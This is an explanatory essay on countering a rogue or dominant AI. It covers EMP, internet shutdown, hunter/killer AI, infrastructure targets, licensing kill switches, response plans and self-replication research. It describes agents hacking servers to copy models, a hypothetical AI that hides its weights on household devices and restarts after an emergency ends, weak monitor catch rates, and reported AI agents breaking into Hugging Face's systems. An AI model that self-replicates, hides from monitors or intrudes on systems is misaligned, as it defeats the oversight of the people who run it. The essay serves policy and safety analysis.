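*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts against an AI outside human control. In his scenario, the AI has spread around the world or soon will, can function without human maintainers, and threatens people on a huge scale. Vermeer chose options that might work globally and that the US government might carry out alone at short notice.

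One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would create an electromagnetic pulse, which produces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold, so the same antenna indoors would pick up only about 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

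Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. By the same arithmetic, covering all of it would take about 1,500. The detonations couldn't be simultaneous, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. An AI could use that time to protect the sites not yet hit. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own weapons.

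Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI can't spread further or coordinate its copies. The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all these networks at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

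The government might have more success with the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this system, and nine of them are based in the United States. However, many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

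Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still work. Even a complete shutdown would leave every copy of the AI intact, and people would have to find the copies without using the internet.

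The remaining option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power. Others, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI independent enough to beat the rogue AI might be too independent for people to control. The digital vermin should ideally have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

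Hunter/killer AI is very similar to the challenger in the hopeful argument from Go. Vermeer thinks it might have one major advantage, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal processing power from scattered devices. A dominant AI would have that advantage instead, because it would own most of the data centres. It would probably control or closely guard the nuclear weapons and the largest networks too. Vermeer's options therefore apply to an earlier stage, when governments still hold most of the power.

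He suggests combining the options, perhaps starting with the hunters, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. The order matters because hunters that spread through the internet could no longer spread once it was down.

### Who would a global blow hurt more?

Vermeer argues that a nuclear pulse would make sense only if it harmed the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it harmed humanity's efforts to survive. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the pulse might mainly destroy the computers and power grids people would need to fight it.

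A blow can fail this test even if it destroys most of what the AI has. Suppose again that the AI has 100 units of capacity and its challenger has 10, and that a pulse destroys 80% of all unshielded equipment. If neither side has any shielding, the AI is left with 20 units and the challenger with 2, so the AI is still ten times as strong. If only the AI had shielded equipment, and had shielded half of it, it would keep 60 units and be thirty times as strong. If only the challenger had shielded equipment, and had shielded 9 of its 10 units, the AI would have 20 units left and the challenger 9.2, so the challenger would be much closer to the AI in strength but still weaker.

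People also need things that machines don't. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an emergency shutdown of power and production would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical supplies. A dominant AI with its own generators could wait out the shutdown while its challenger's human allies went hungry.

A narrower blow would pass the test more easily. For example, if the AI's copies received their orders through a channel that nobody else used, blocking it would do people very little harm.

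### What would be hardest to replace?

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. Some of these might be enough for the AI to survive in one region. Spare sites protect the AI only if they don't fail for the same reason as the sites they back up, and a loss lasts until the AI can replace what it lost. The replacement times below come from human companies, and an AI with a large robot workforce might be faster.

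**Large data centres** would be fairly quick to replace if the AI had chips in reserve. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, then doubled the number in another 92. An AI needs sites of this size mainly to train new versions of itself and to run a great many copies at once. Losing them would weaken it immediately, but the remaining copies could keep working in smaller buildings.

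Information can be harder to replace than the building that holds it. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, stopped more than 600 public services. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. A dominant AI would presumably back up its own weights, but it might be less careful with the records it used to run its mines and factories.

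**Chip production** is the most concentrated of these needs. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips, and that replacing its factories elsewhere would take at least three years. New factories in other countries have probably reduced Taiwan's share since then, but they still depend on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest patterns. Even limited damage can take months to repair. A fire at a Renesas chip factory in Japan in March 2021 disrupted production for about three months.

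An AI that lost its chip factories would still have its chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors in 2024, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 processors per year. Even if every fault destroyed a processor, an AI that couldn't replace any would still have about three-quarters of them after three years, when new factories might be ready. A blow against chip production would weaken the AI very slowly. It would help the challenger most if the challenger could keep making chips in the meantime, but the contest would then be a long war of attrition.

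Losing **electricity** affects an AI much faster, since a data centre without backup power stops immediately. How long the outage lasts depends on whether the equipment is intact. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity, and operators restored nearly all of it within a day. Destroyed transformers take far longer to replace. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that buyers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks for large ones.

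A power grid can often work around damage. In April 2013, one or more gunmen damaged 17 large transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The power company avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, and repaired the substation in 27 days. A dominant AI could also build power stations beside its data centres. An attack on the public grid might then weaken the AI only a little and mostly harm people.

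**Communications** traffic is heavily concentrated in some places but has many alternative routes. Repairs can be slow where there are no alternatives. A volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international internet cable in January 2022, and it took five weeks to restore the connection.

Cutting the AI's communications would leave its machines intact but unable to work together. This might help a challenger more than destroying some of the machines would. Suppose the AI's 100 units were split into 20 isolated groups of five. A challenger with 10 units would be twice as strong as any one group and could attack them one at a time. The challenger would have to keep its own communications working and defeat enough groups before the AI reconnected the rest. The groups would probably also have instructions for being cut off.

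**The process that sets the AI's goals and issues its updates** is the only one of these targets that would let the challenger redirect the AI. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes regularly resetting an AI's copies to a trusted version. If the AI did this and a challenger secretly replaced the trusted version with an aligned one, the resets would spread the replacement, much as Emotet's update system spread the police's file.

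An attacker can go unnoticed in an update system for a long time. In 2020, hackers hid their code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and more than eight months passed before anyone exposed the attack. A dominant AI would probably check its updates much more carefully than those customers did, and could require several separate sites to approve them.

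The challenger would also need more than the ability to send orders, because the copies might refuse an order that conflicted with the goals in their weights, even if it carried a valid signature. To change those goals, the challenger would have to replace or retrain the weights. If the challenger could only block updates, the copies would keep pursuing their existing goals, and the AI would weaken only as its software went out of date.

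It is hard to say how quickly an AI could replace a compromised update process. It might need only minutes if it had an independent second channel. If every channel relied on the same stolen keys, the copies might be unable to tell the AI's orders from the challenger's. The update process is probably the best target for a decisive exploit, but the AI also has strong reason to guard it most closely.

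### Could people build in a shared dependence?

People could deliberately build a shared dependence into AI systems before any of them became dominant. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 that AI chips should work only with a valid licence. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should need regular authorisation from computers under human control, enforced by the robots' hardware so that software couldn't override it.

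With such a system, a challenger could stop all the chips and robots without having to find each one, by blocking the renewal of their licences. But if the licences lasted thirty days, the AI would have up to thirty days to get around the restriction or seize the computers that issue the licences. It could also start making chips without the restriction years before anyone tried to block renewals. The think tank acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need better protection against sophisticated attacks, and that all the countries with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate.

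### How well can AI systems copy themselves?

Each additional copy of an AI is one more target a blow would have to hit. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could create copies on other computers without human help. They told the agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a language model there, along with the software that lets it act. The table shows how often this produced a working copy, excluding runs in which the agent refused.

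| Agent | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights, which are on their companies' servers. Anyone can download the Qwen models. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the first instruction.

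A population of copies grows only if each copy creates, on average, more than one other before someone removes it. At the third step of a chain of copies, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in about 6% of the attempts it didn't refuse, so a copy would need about 16 such attempts per success. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If each attempt took an hour, the population would grow even at this success rate, as long as the copies could find enough vulnerable servers.

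Finding servers to copy itself to may be the hardest part of an AI's spread, and Air and colleagues didn't test it. Their agents already knew which server to attack, and it had no firewall or intrusion detection. The server also needed a powerful graphics processor, which few servers on the internet have. In Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says that sending around 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would attract attention.

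Smaller models would be easier to hide. In October 2026, Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* described simplified tests by Anthropic that left out some security steps. In these tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole copying process, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled. But Anthropic thought small models might be only months away from copying themselves onto household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

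Some other assessments are more cautious. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it considers conflict, but it covers only systems released by mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, notes that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers from cloud companies. In AISI's tests from late 2025, the best models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* still considered agents incapable of fully autonomous replication with publicly available techniques. The newer experiments have made some of this caution about laboratory capabilities outdated, but the caution about whether models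 could spread through well-defended networks still holds.

These experiments all copy existing files. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't write them out from memory. The paper investigates whether a model could instead write a program that trains a successor. Its first tests use tiny models, of between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, whose successors only have to repeat the same process. To replace a large model fully, a successor would have to acquire all of the original's knowledge. If a challenger destroyed every stored copy of a dominant AI's weights, the AI would therefore probably have to be retrained almost from scratch by someone or something that still had the means.

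All this is very far from running a dominant system, because a copy on a hijacked server controls only that server and perhaps whatever it can hack from there. A dominant AI would own most computers, so it wouldn't need to break into them to copy itself. Its ability to spread would matter more after a successful blow, when a few surviving copies might have to take over other people's machines, much as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

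### What do response plans propose instead?

Plans for responding to a rogue AI rely on a series of steps rather than one decisive blow. Gruetzemacher's plan starts with containment, which means cutting the AI off from the infrastructure it needs. Containment can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as it can't act freely. People then have to neutralise the AI before they restore the infrastructure, because otherwise the AI could start again.

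How to contain an AI depends on whether it is working against people. If several AI systems interact badly by accident, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which stop them automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that pause stock trading during a crash. Against a hostile AI, he recommends escalating gradually. People would first isolate individual systems, then shut down networks and data centres, and finally turn off power and production. They would keep each measure in place until they confirmed that the AI was no longer a threat.

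Confirming that no copy of the AI survived could be extremely difficult. Gruetzemacher imagines a hostile AI that divides its weights among household devices and leaves behind a small program that restarts it when the program finds news reports that the emergency is ending. If the AI were the size of Qwen3.5-122B, whose files take up about 119 gigabytes, and each device held one gigabyte, 119 devices could store a complete copy, and about 1,200 could store ten. The AI would run very slowly in this form, but it could wait for better hardware. The surest remedies are to leave the networks off indefinitely or replace them along with the computers, and Gruetzemacher doubts that people would do either unless the damage had been nearly existential.

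People would also have to know what they were fighting. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far. Participants wanted faster ways to analyse such an attack, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written in advance.

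It would be much easier to act before the AI spread. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that governments help protect model weights from theft. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) expect people to lose control gradually, which could leave time to respond. They propose warning levels from 0, where nothing unusual has happened, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

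Some companies have started to prepare. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff must pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates, according to Axios, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But in ten rounds of tests on the same 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitor for Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 8 every time and never caught 20.

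Most of these plans would come too late against a dominant AI, because they assume that people still control the networks and power stations. Gruetzemacher distinguishes between situations where regaining control would take extreme sacrifices and those where it would be impossible, and regaining it from a dominant AI would be close to impossible. He recommends preparing for this, for example by fitting large power stations with physical off switches that no software can bypass. If some of those switches still worked after an AI had become dominant, a challenger's human allies could use them to cut the dominant AI's power during an attack. They would have to find its hidden copies before they could safely restore power.
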